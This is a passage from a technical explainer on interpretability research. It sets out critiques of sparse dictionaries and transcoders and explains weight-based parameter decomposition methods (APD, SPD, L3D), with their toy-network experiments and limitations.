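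Dictionaries' errors suggest that they miss something systematic. When reconstructions from OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Engels and others showing that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of a dictionary's error, including its direction, which would not be true of random noise.

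Sparse dictionaries give each latent one direction by design. A different method could look for circles or planes in the same activations, but it would still have to establish whether the network uses them.

### Structure in the data or in the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post written at Apollo Research, argues that activations alone can't settle that question. Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain patterns from the data as well as patterns the network uses. A method that looks for the simplest description of the activations may therefore return "features of the activations" when researchers wanted "features of the model". The post supports this with four imagined cases.

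Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve. The model hasn't learned this and treats them as unrelated. Its activations still contain the curve, so a dictionary will describe it, and a researcher may mistake the curve for something the model has learned.

In the second case, the model does use a curve but divides it differently from the dictionary. The model might use 100 directions, closely spaced where precision matters and far apart elsewhere, while the dictionary covers the curve with 500 latents. We can only learn which parts of the curve need precision by examining the later layers.

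The third case has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose later layers read color and shape separately. A dictionary with latents for blue, red, square and circle needs two of them to represent each object. A dictionary with a latent for each combination needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favors the combinations.

Sparsity doesn't always favor combinations. If three items from each of two sets are present at once, there are nine combinations but only six separate items, and a well-tuned dictionary would learn the separate items. The post's defenders gave an example of this kind when a reader raised the issue. They claim that the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the network uses, whether that description uses combinations or separate items.

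This argument also applies to the Matryoshka repair. Bussmann and colleagues found that their autoencoders were less likely to merge independent concepts such as "red" and "triangle" into one latent. Separating them is an improvement if the network processes color and shape separately, but it is wrong if later layers use the combination. The post describes building in a preference for separation as a guess about the network's structure, and the activations of one layer can't show whether the guess is right.

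In the fourth case, a dictionary describes byproducts of a computation. An MLP with ten neurons approximates $x^2$ with a weighted sum of ten functions of the form $\text{ReLU}(ax+b)$. The ten neuron values form a vector, and the next matrix projects it onto a single direction. The vector also varies along the nine perpendicular directions, so a dictionary describes them too, even though they have no effect on the output.

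In such a small network, anyone can find the right direction by looking at the output matrix. But a layer of 40,000 neurons could compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, with the sets of neurons overlapping. A dictionary may then return many latents that look meaningful because they are related to a real subtask, even though the later layers never read those directions.

Readers of the post proposed testing latents by intervention. They argued that if changing a latent changes the output in the expected way, the network must be using that direction. This answers the first case well, and it is why results like the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" matter. It works less well for the colored shapes, because suppressing a "blue square" latent would change the output even if the network used "blue" and "square" separately. An intervention can therefore show that a direction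 matters without showing that it is one of the network's own units.

Other readers questioned whether this difference matters, since "blue square" is as informative as "blue" and "square" to researchers who want to know which concepts are present. The reply was that the raw neuron values also contain everything the network represents, without reconstruction error, and that a decomposition is meant to find how the network itself divides that information. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A good translation into human concepts may be enough for an auditor looking for signs of deception, but predicting how the model would behave on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which variables it uses.

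One reader defended the use of activations, arguing that weights alone have no meaning. Someone could understand every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Researchers need real inputs to find out what A and B are.

The post's defenders agreed that they had no conclusive argument and pointed to the "may" in the title. All four cases are imagined, and the post doesn't estimate how often real dictionaries go wrong in these ways. Its argument also applies only to methods that treat each layer's activations in isolation. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is a multiple of the one direction that matters, so a method that combines activations with gradients could find that direction.

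Transcoders also use information from more than one place, since they predict a layer's output from its input. But a reader described an MLP that rotates a plane without using the fact that all the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could still learn a separate latent for each segment of the curve and predict where the MLP sends that segment. The post's defenders agreed that ordinary transcoders have many of the same problems as sparse autoencoders.

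The choice of training data appears to affect what a dictionary contains. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had them. Dividing weights would not remove this dependence entirely. Sharkey told Filan that some of it is unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs, and he recommended using as broad a range of data as possible.

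### A different function from the original

A transcoder predicts a layer's output using a different function from the layer's own. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this makes the transcoder hard to relate to the network's weights and nonlinearities, which perform the actual computation. Each latent has its own encoder, decoder and threshold, and need not correspond to any row or column of the original matrices.

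Braun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer that applies one linear map. Suppose the map is a rotation, which a single matrix describes completely. A transcoder can represent the same layer as a long list of latents, each of which detects a common type of input and outputs the rotated version. A larger dictionary can make the list finer and sparser. Its predictions may be accurate on all the training data, but the list doesn't show that the layer performs a rotation.

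Splitting a feature into many latents also makes circuits harder to read, because it adds connections between latents, many of which repeat the same information. Ordinary dictionary training does not encourage these connections to be sparse. Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to avoid this splitting, because its components must add up to the original weight matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw two practical consequences. First, an investigator who finds a latent responsible for an unwanted behavior can change it in the substitute, but won't learn from this which of the model's weights to change, or what else changing them would affect. Second, the substitute may fail on new data. In the rotation example, the original layer would rotate an unfamiliar input correctly, whereas the transcoder might have no suitable latent for it.

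The gap may be smaller in practice than this example suggests. If many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", researchers can trace those latents back to particular weights. Attribution graphs built from neurons avoid the objection, and the form of the function hardly matters for generating hypotheses. The objection is strongest against the more ambitious claim that a transcoder explains how the layer works. It doesn't apply in the same form to sparse autoencoders, which aren't trained to reproduce a computation.

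### Attention and computations across layers

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to find features spread over the neurons of one layer. Features may also be spread over several attention heads or layers, and Sharkey and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the method to these cases.

Dictionary researchers have made some progress with attention. They can train an autoencoder on the output of a whole attention layer, as Bussmann and colleagues did in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Because this output combines what the heads produce, one latent can represent something that several heads produced together. But the latent describes only the layer's output, so the attention pattern remains unexplained, as it does in attribution graphs.

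A more direct approach is low-rank sparse attention, which replaces the attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The result is comparable to a transcoder, but for attention. The objection from functional form also applies here, because the small heads have their own weights, which researchers still have to relate to the original ones.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) help with features that persist over several layers, but they carry the risk that the Copenhagen example illustrated. Sharkey and colleagues point out more generally that it is not straightforward to turn a representation distributed over layers into a causal description of the network's mechanisms.

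These difficulties come partly from working with activations. Attention and MLP layers transform activations in different ways, so a method that imitates the transformation needs a different design for each. But both store what they have learned in matrices, and a parameter component can include parts of any of these matrices. Braun and colleagues therefore argue that one parameter decomposition method could in principle handle every architecture.

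The critics' own first parameter decomposition method could be biased toward computations within a single layer. It favored simple components and measured a component's complexity by adding up the ranks of its matrices. A computation spread over two layers could therefore count as more complex than essentially the same computation in one layer, making it harder to find.

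## The case for decomposing weights, and the first method for it

Braun and colleagues argue for dividing a network's weights because the weights carry out its computation, whereas activations are the results. Training changes only a network's parameters, so whatever the network has learned to do must be stored there. All the weights can be written as one long list, or vector, and every training step moves that vector a little. Braun and colleagues think it natural to look in the same vector space for the network's mechanisms, meaning the separate steps of its algorithm.

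Suppose a language model has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Altering the weights along this vector would change the output on a text that calls for the fact. Researchers should be able to subtract the vector without changing the output on a text about tax law. The same should be true of most of a large model's mechanisms on any one text.

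A vector in parameter space can also act on a whole plane of activations, whereas a dictionary's latent has a single direction. But the argument assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and say that only experiments can show whether large networks satisfy it. They are hopeful because it holds in theorists' designs for networks that compute more functions than they have neurons.

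### What counts as a mechanism

If a feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism, mechanisms are more basic than features, and some mechanisms have no matching feature. In the interview with Filan, Sharkey described a network that squeezes its input into a few dimensions, rotates the result and expands it again. The network uses the whole rotation for every input, so the rotation is a mechanism, but no particular property of the input activates it.

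Since many sets of components have the same sum, Braun and colleagues need a rule for preferring one. They take it from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best. They want a short description of the machinery a network uses on each input, and this leads them to three demands:

- The components should be faithful, which here means only that they sum to the original weights.
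- They should be minimal, in that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- They should be simple, in that each component involves as few matrices, and matrices of as low a rank, as possible.

The simplicity requirement rules out treating the whole network as one component, which would otherwise qualify because it sums to itself and the network would use only one component on any input. The faithfulness requirement rules out components made of new weights that only imitate the network, like a transcoder's.

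A small calculation shows where minimality and simplicity come from. Suppose there are $C = 1{,}024$ components, all of rank one, and it takes $\alpha = 8$ bits to state how much one of them contributes. Stating this for every component takes 8,192 bits. If only three contribute, it is cheaper to list those three. Picking one out of 1,024 takes $\log_2 C = 10$ bits, so the list takes 3 × 18 = 54 bits. A component of higher rank needs only one label but a separate strength for each rank, so the description length for an input $x$ is

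$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$. The first term counts active components and the second adds up their ranks.

This formula also determines when two pieces belong together. Two active rank-one pieces cost 36 bits as separate components and 26 bits as one. But the merged component still costs 26 bits on inputs that use only one of the pieces, which would cost 18 bits alone. Merging therefore saves bits here if both pieces are used on more than 44% of the inputs that use at least one. The size of a mechanism depends partly on $\alpha$, which the researcher chooses. A larger $\alpha$ raises the threshold for merging, until every component has rank one. If $\alpha$ is zero, the shortest description is a single component containing the whole network.

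The decomposition also depends on the inputs. Filan asked about a car, where the steering wheel and the speedometer are always in use together, so the method might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey agreed that researchers need inputs varied enough to include cases where only one of the two matters.

Even components that sum correctly and are sparsely used may have nothing to do with the network. Imagine a set of expert networks, each trained separately to do one of the model's tasks, plus a last component equal to the model's weights minus all the experts. The total is right, and one expert is enough for any input, but the experts need not resemble anything in the model. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that researchers be able to remove the unused components in any combination and by any amount:

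$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \,|\, \theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of the model's weights and $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The factor $\gamma_c$ is 1 for every component in use and can take any value from 0 to 1 for the others. The false decomposition fails this test because removing only some of the unused experts leaves a meaningless mixture of weights.

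### How the method works

Nobody can check every combination, so Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), relies on an estimate. It starts with $C$ random vectors, each with as many entries as the network has parameters, and adjusts them over many training steps, each of which has four stages.

In the first two stages, APD runs the network forward on an input and then backward, to find how sensitive each output $f_o$ is to each weight. It combines these gradients with each component to give an attribution, which estimates how much the outputs would change without that component:

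$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(g_o \cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Here $g_o$ is the gradient of output $f_o$ with respect to all the weights, and its dot product with the component $P_c$ estimates how much that output would change if the component were removed. The formula averages the squares of these estimates over the $d$ outputs and takes the square root. For example, if a network's only output is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, the gradient with respect to the weights on the input (3, 0) is (3, 0). A component (2, 0) has an attribution of 6, which is exactly how much the output would fall without it, and a component (0, 5) has an attribution of 0. In a network with several layers, the attribution is only an approximation.

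In the third stage, APD keeps the components with the largest attributions and runs the network again using only their sum, $\kappa(x)$. As in a BatchTopK autoencoder, the researcher sets the average number of components kept per input, $k$, and APD selects across a whole batch. In the smallest experiment, $k$ was 0.211 and a batch had 2,048 inputs, so APD kept the 432 largest attributions. The average can be below one there because about three-quarters of the inputs contained no features.

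In the fourth stage, a second backward pass adjusts the components to reduce the total loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f(x|\theta^*),\, f(x|\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term penalizes any gap between the components' sum and the original weights. The second measures the difference $D$ between the original output and the output from the selected components alone, which trains those components to be sufficient. It doesn't count components, since $k$ already fixes their number. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the hidden activations to match, because components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

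The third term penalizes rank. The factor $s_c(x)$ is 1 for selected components and 0 for the rest, and the $\lambda$s are singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input along different directions. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. Gradient descent can't minimize a count, so APD instead penalizes the singular values raised to a power $p$ of at most 1. For example, a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 and one with singular values 3 and 4 both have squared entries that add up to 25. With $p = 1$, the penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, so it favors the first, which has rank one.

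### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the toy model of superposition, which compresses five features into two numbers and recovers them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each of the five columns of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The natural mechanisms are five matrices of the same shape as $W$, each keeping one column and setting the others to zero. For the first feature, this is

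$$Z^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} w_{11} & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ w_{21} & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To see why one column is enough, suppose the columns have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each bias is −0.31, and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. With the full matrix $W$, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. With $Z^{(1)}$ in place of $W$, the readings are 1 for the first feature and zero for the rest, and the output after the bias and the ReLU is the same.

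The five matrices each have rank one and sum to $W$, and the network needs only one of them for each feature present. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could not find them because it returns at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

APD found them. The columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, and 0.996 in a larger model with 40 features in 10 dimensions. But they were too short, at about 89% of the true length in the small model and 94% in the large one. Since the components still summed to $W$, the missing part of each column must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that a conflict between the rank penalty and the reconstruction term causes this shrinkage. The small model was so hard to decompose that they had to change how they computed the attributions.

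### More functions than neurons

The toy model of superposition mainly stores and retrieves features. To test APD on computation, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 100 inputs, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network had to return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Each input had a fixed random direction in the 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carried $x_i$ through to the output, so the network's single MLP had to compute only the 100 ReLU functions, using 50 neurons.

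The trained network had a lower error than it could have reached by giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It treated all 100 inputs about equally, using several neurons for each. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They avoided the established term, computation in superposition, because they weren't sure that the network relied on its inputs being sparse.

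The researchers started APD with 130 components, expecting some to fall out of use during training. For each of the 100 functions, APD learned a component that used much the same neurons as the original network, again with some shrinkage. They then removed half of the components at random. The error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but it rose a lot if they removed those too. Some components also computed part of a second function.

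In another experiment, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two MLPs in successive layers. APD learned components that used neurons in both layers, as they had hoped a method that divides weights would. More components handled two functions than in the one-layer network.

APD was also tested on a two-layer network built by hand to compute four wavy functions, using ten neurons for each, so the right division was known in advance. APD mostly separated the four functions, but even in the best of many runs it put some weights in the wrong component.

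Filan objected that the main experiments seemed to test representations more than mechanisms, since each correct component matched one input. Sharkey shared the concern. He said it was harder to train networks with several computational steps and still know the correct components, and suggested the network with a rotation in the middle as a better test. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried a version of this test in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the toy model of superposition, and APD failed to find the correct components.

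### Was the network computing in superposition?

A more serious problem concerns the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped to develop APD, supervised a study that traced the network's advantage to an accident of its design. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026), the explanation begins with the random input directions. These are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and as a result the residual stream delivers each $x_i$ mixed with small amounts of the other inputs. If the columns of $W_E$ are the input directions, the residual stream contributes $W_E^\top W_E\, x$ to the output instead of $x$. The MLP has to make up the difference, so its real task is to compute

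$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. One might expect the extra term $Mx$ to make the task harder. In fact, it is what allowed the network to beat the obvious strategy. That strategy has an average squared error of 1/6 on each function it ignores and none on the others, or 0.083 overall. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the trained network did no better than this on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices for $M$, larger entries led to lower error, up to a point. They also took a network trained with the mixing term and continued its training without it, and its error immediately rose to that of the obvious strategy.

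Their title includes "probably" because they could not fully work out how the network uses $M$. Their closest attempt, a set of weights derived from $M$ alone, also beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained network.

Their result makes it doubtful that the network had 100 separate ReLU mechanisms, and Braun and colleagues had judged APD by whether it found them. APD may still have described the network's weights correctly, since its components used much the same neurons as the original network and the removal test still shows that most components were unnecessary on any one input. The two-layer network had the same task and the same kind of residual stream, so whether it had separate mechanisms is also doubtful. The toy model of superposition is unaffected, but it can't show that APD separates computations that share neurons.

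A suitable test now exists. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which gives large errors more weight. Suppose the network can have errors of 1 and 0 on two functions, or 0.8 on both. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the usual loss is lower when the network ignores one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new loss is lower when it handles both.

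The network trained this way computed all 100 functions about equally well. The obvious strategy's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. When the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto another input's set of the same size, the largest output was always the one for the second input. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim proposed this network as a test for APD and its successor but reported no results from such a test.

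### Cost and the choice of $k$

APD needs too much memory and computation for language models. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so dividing the four-layer model with 67 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers. APD also needs a backward pass for every output, and that model has 50,277 outputs. Braun and colleagues expected that later versions could reduce both requirements, and pointed out that training dictionaries for every layer of a network also takes a lot of computation.

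Choosing $k$ is a harder problem. In the network with 100 functions, one input was present on average. With $k = 1$, however, some batches contained more inputs than APD could select components for, and training pushed single components to handle two functions. Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 to avoid this, but APD could then select more components than most batches needed, and it spread some functions over several of them. Restricting each component to rank one in each matrix largely solved the problem.

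Sharkey told Filan that the team had chosen $k$ by searching for values that gave the expected answer. This is possible only if researchers already know the answer, which they don't for a language model. Choosing $k$ this way also weakens the evidence from the toy models, which shows that APD can find the right decomposition with suitable settings but not that it would find it without guidance.

The expected answer could be wrong. In the network with 100 functions, APD divided the MLP's output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function, and Braun and colleagues accepted this. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same network with the successor method, they found a single component of rank 50 that was active on every input. They now think APD divided this matrix wrongly because of a poor choice of $k$. The output matrix contains half of the weights that APD had to divide.

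The attributions are another source of error, because APD uses gradients, which measure the effect of a small change, to estimate the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Small changes to its weights barely alter this, so the components responsible may have attributions close to zero, even though removing them would change the output completely. The successor method therefore replaces gradients with ablations. It also does not require choosing $k$, and it succeeded on a network with three MLP layers, whereas APD had difficulty with anything deeper than two.

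## Finding weight components by random ablation

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which replaced APD's gradients with ablations. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company they had joined, compares SPD to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without letting it fall.

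### How the method works

SPD has the same aims as APD, but it builds components out of rank-one subcomponents. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top$$

where the researcher chooses the number of pieces, $C$. This saves a great deal of memory. In the four-layer language model, an MLP matrix has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million, whereas a rank-one piece of it takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. SPD also has no need for APD's rank penalty, which probably caused its components to shrink.

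In each training step, SPD first runs the original network on an input. For each subcomponent, it takes the dot product of the activation entering the matrix with the direction $v$ that the subcomponent reads. A tiny MLP, separate for each subcomponent, converts this number into a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, which predicts how much the network needs the subcomponent on this input. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent must stay at full strength, 0.95 means SPD can weaken it by up to 5%, and 0 means SPD can weaken it by any amount or remove it.

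SPD then tests the prediction. It draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, computes a mask $m$, and multiplies the subcomponent by it:

$$m_c^l = g_c^l + (1 - g_c^l)\,r_c^l, \qquad W'^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c^l\, u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top$$

The mask is a random value between $g$ and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0.4 gets a strength between 0.4 and 1. SPD runs the network again with the masked matrices $W'$ and compares the result with the original output.

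Finally, it adjusts the subcomponents and the small MLPs together to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p$$

The first three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top\Big\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = D\big(f(x\,|\,W'^1,\dots,W'^L),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big)$$

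$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} D\big(f(x\,|\,W^1,\dots,W'^l,\dots,W^L),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$ penalizes any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the network's $N$ weights. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$ measures the difference $D$ between the original output and the output with all $L$ matrices masked at once. Masking them all at once gives a noisy signal, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$ repeats the comparison with one matrix masked at a time. The last term penalizes importance, because otherwise the small MLPs could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input and never make an error.

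A network with a single weight of 3 and a single subcomponent shows how these terms interact. On an input of 1, the output should be 3. If $g$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 3. If $g$ is 0.5, the error is 0.75, and if $g$ is 1, the error is 0. The penalty on importance has a small coefficient (0.003 in the smallest experiment), so here $g$ settles just below 1. On an input of 0, the output is 0 whatever the mask, so only the penalty affects $g$, and $g$ falls to 0.

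SPD's importance penalty also discourages pointless splitting. If SPD splits a subcomponent that is necessary for the network's output, both halves are necessary, so each has an importance close to 1 and the penalty roughly doubles. In a sparse dictionary with a penalty on the squares of its latent values, splitting would instead lower the penalty. Replacing one latent of value 1 with two of value 0.5 would cut it from 1 to 0.5.

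SPD also avoids a weakness in APD's training, where the output loss corrected only the components selected for an input. A component wrongly left out got no correction from that input. In SPD, a subcomponent with importance 0 is still partly present most of the time, so training can raise its importance if the output depends on it.

### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant components completely and check that the output stays the same, though this would be simpler. For each data point $x$, they invent a component $\theta_x$ that produces the network's output on $x$ when it is the only component present. Its importance is 1 on $x$ and 0 on everything else. They then add one last component, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented components, and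 never count it as important.

This decomposition has the right sum, uses one component per input and reproduces every output on the training data. But it is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network, so it doesn't show how the network computes its outputs or what it would do on a new input. The separately trained experts that Braun and colleagues wanted to rule out were a milder form of the same problem.

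Random masks expose the lookup table because they leave fragments of the other entries in the network. The same thing happens on a smaller scale if someone splits a single weight of 3 into three parts, +3, +3 and −3, and marks only the first as important. On an input of 1, all three parts together give 3, and so does the first part alone, so the split passes the simpler test. With random masks $m_2$ and $m_3$ on the other two parts, the output is $3 + 3m_2 - 3m_3$, and the mean squared error is

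$$\mathbb{E}\big[(3m_2 - 3m_3)^2\big] = 9\left(\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}\right) = 1.5$$

because a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. Training can get rid of this error by marking the second and third parts as important, which raises the penalty, or by shrinking both to zero, which doesn't. Shrinking them leaves a single part of 3, which is the right answer.

The worst masks cause larger errors than the average mask. If $m_2$ is 1 and $m_3$ is 0, the output is 6 and the squared error is 9, six times the average. The gap grows with the number of canceling pairs. With 100 such pairs, the errors from random masking mostly cancel and the mean squared error is 150, but the worst masks give a squared error of 90,000. Bushnaq and colleagues later added worst-case masks to the training for this reason.

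If unimportant components can be removed in any combination, explanations of single inputs can be merged. Suppose the network needs the components $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ on input $x_2$. The extra components in $S_2$ are unimportant on $x_1$, so including them should make no difference there, and the same is true of the extra components in $S_1$ on $x_2$. A network made of both sets should therefore give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could in principle keep combining sets until they could explain, say, how a model closes brackets, and then broader behaviors. Entries in a lookup table can't be combined like this, because adding a second entry spoils the output of the first.

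Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent may be causally important even if removing it doesn't change the output, because some networks compensate for missing parts.

The demand may be too strict if taken literally. In a network with superposition, parts that are unneeded for an input can still slightly affect the output, and some combination of masks might add many of these small effects together. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much of this a good decomposition should tolerate. They suggest that it should at least withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform when they study or edit the model. This standard is reasonable for practical work, but it depends partly on what researchers plan to do.

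### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on several of the networks used to test APD and on some harder ones. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, they started with 20 subcomponents. Training shrank 15 of them almost to nothing, and the other five matched the five columns of the weight matrix. These five had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns, and their average length was 99.3% of the true length, compared with about 89% for APD. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the two averages were 1.000 and 101.0%.

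SPD also found one subcomponent per feature in the first matrix of the versions where APD had failed, which have an identity matrix (which leaves its input unchanged) in the middle. It split the identity matrix into two pieces in the smaller network and ten in the larger one. These are the smallest possible numbers, since a matrix of rank n is the sum of at least n rank-one pieces. The individual pieces have no meaning, because many other sets of pieces have the same sum, but the network needs them together on almost every input, which shows that they belong to one component.

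In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD divided the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Each used the same neurons as the original network, with almost the same weights. But this run had exactly 100 subcomponents available per matrix, so it couldn't show whether SPD would have left surplus ones unused in the input matrix. The deeper networks provide better evidence, because SPD started with more subcomponents than there were functions. It had 400 for a two-layer network with 100 functions and 500 for a three-layer network with 102 functions. In both cases it found one component per function, spread over all the layers.

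Results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting values, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents' effects were consistently a little too large, for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand. Bhagat and colleagues' doubt about whether such networks have a separate mechanism for each function also applies here. SPD's clearest advantage over APD is therefore on the toy models of superposition, where the right answer is undisputed.

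The researcher still has to choose how heavily to penalize importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty too low on the network with 100 functions, several subcomponents became important for the same function. When they set it too high, the output matrix split into about one piece per function, much as it had with APD, and many importance values fell far below 1. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this second error to negative masks, which arose because SPD had allowed importance values slightly below zero to keep training from stalling. Once they prevented negative masks, the spurious pieces largely disappeared.

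Goodfire acknowledges that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to such settings and that it had been tested only on models whose mechanisms were already known. For other models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and choosing settings that recover it. They also grouped the toy networks' subcomponents into components by eye, which wouldn't work for a language model.

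### Dividing gradients instead of weights

Two months before SPD, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a different way to find parts in a network's weight space. Its method, L3D, compares the network's output on one input with its output on a randomly chosen reference input, then computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. This gradient has one entry per weight and shows which small changes to the weights would move the output toward the reference output or away from it.

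In the earlier example of a network with output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, this gradient is a multiple of (1, 0) on the input (3, 0), whatever the reference, and a multiple of (0, 1) on (0, 5). Gradients collected over many inputs therefore point along the parts of the network that those inputs use. L3D learns a set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any one gradient $\nabla_W D$:

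$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly each direction is present in the gradient, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from them. The method is much like a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients instead of activations. Each direction may have a rank higher than one, up to a limit the researcher sets.

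L3D's directions don't have to add up to the original weights, and the method is as likely to return a direction as its opposite. It shows where the network is sensitive but, unlike APD and SPD, doesn't divide the weights into portions.

L3D found the expected directions in several toy networks. For five features in two dimensions, it found one direction per feature, but its reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attributed to interference between features. A harder network output weighted sums of its ten inputs, so different computations shared weights. The reconstruction error was 6.4%, and coefficients computed from the directions closely matched the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). In a network with 30 inputs that occurred in groups of five, L3D found a direction for each of the six groups and left its two extra directions unused.

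The error was highest, at 32%, in a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. This was partly because Chrisman and colleagues always kept 10% of the directions. With only five directions, they kept an average of half a direction for each set of inputs. Even so, moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching input.

They also applied L3D to one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 directions the error was 40%, but many directions had recognizable roles. For example, one mattered most when the model had to predict what follows "Thank", and another when it had to supply a name after "Lily and". In a block of an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but the directions were harder to interpret, and 40% of them were never used.

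These experiments are preliminary and used little computing power and almost no tuning. A more basic limitation is that gradients describe only small changes, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues abandoned them in SPD. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large networks have more weights than they need. They also ask whether a decomposition should include mechanisms that every input relies on, which a search for sparsely used directions may miss.

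### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD itself to transformers. Christensen and Smith first had to change how SPD predicts importance. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for predicting what comes next, but an MLP that sees one token at a time may have to give both the same importance. They therefore put a small attention layer in front of the MLPs, so that the prediction can depend on the other tokens. On texts of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from nine steps a second to six.

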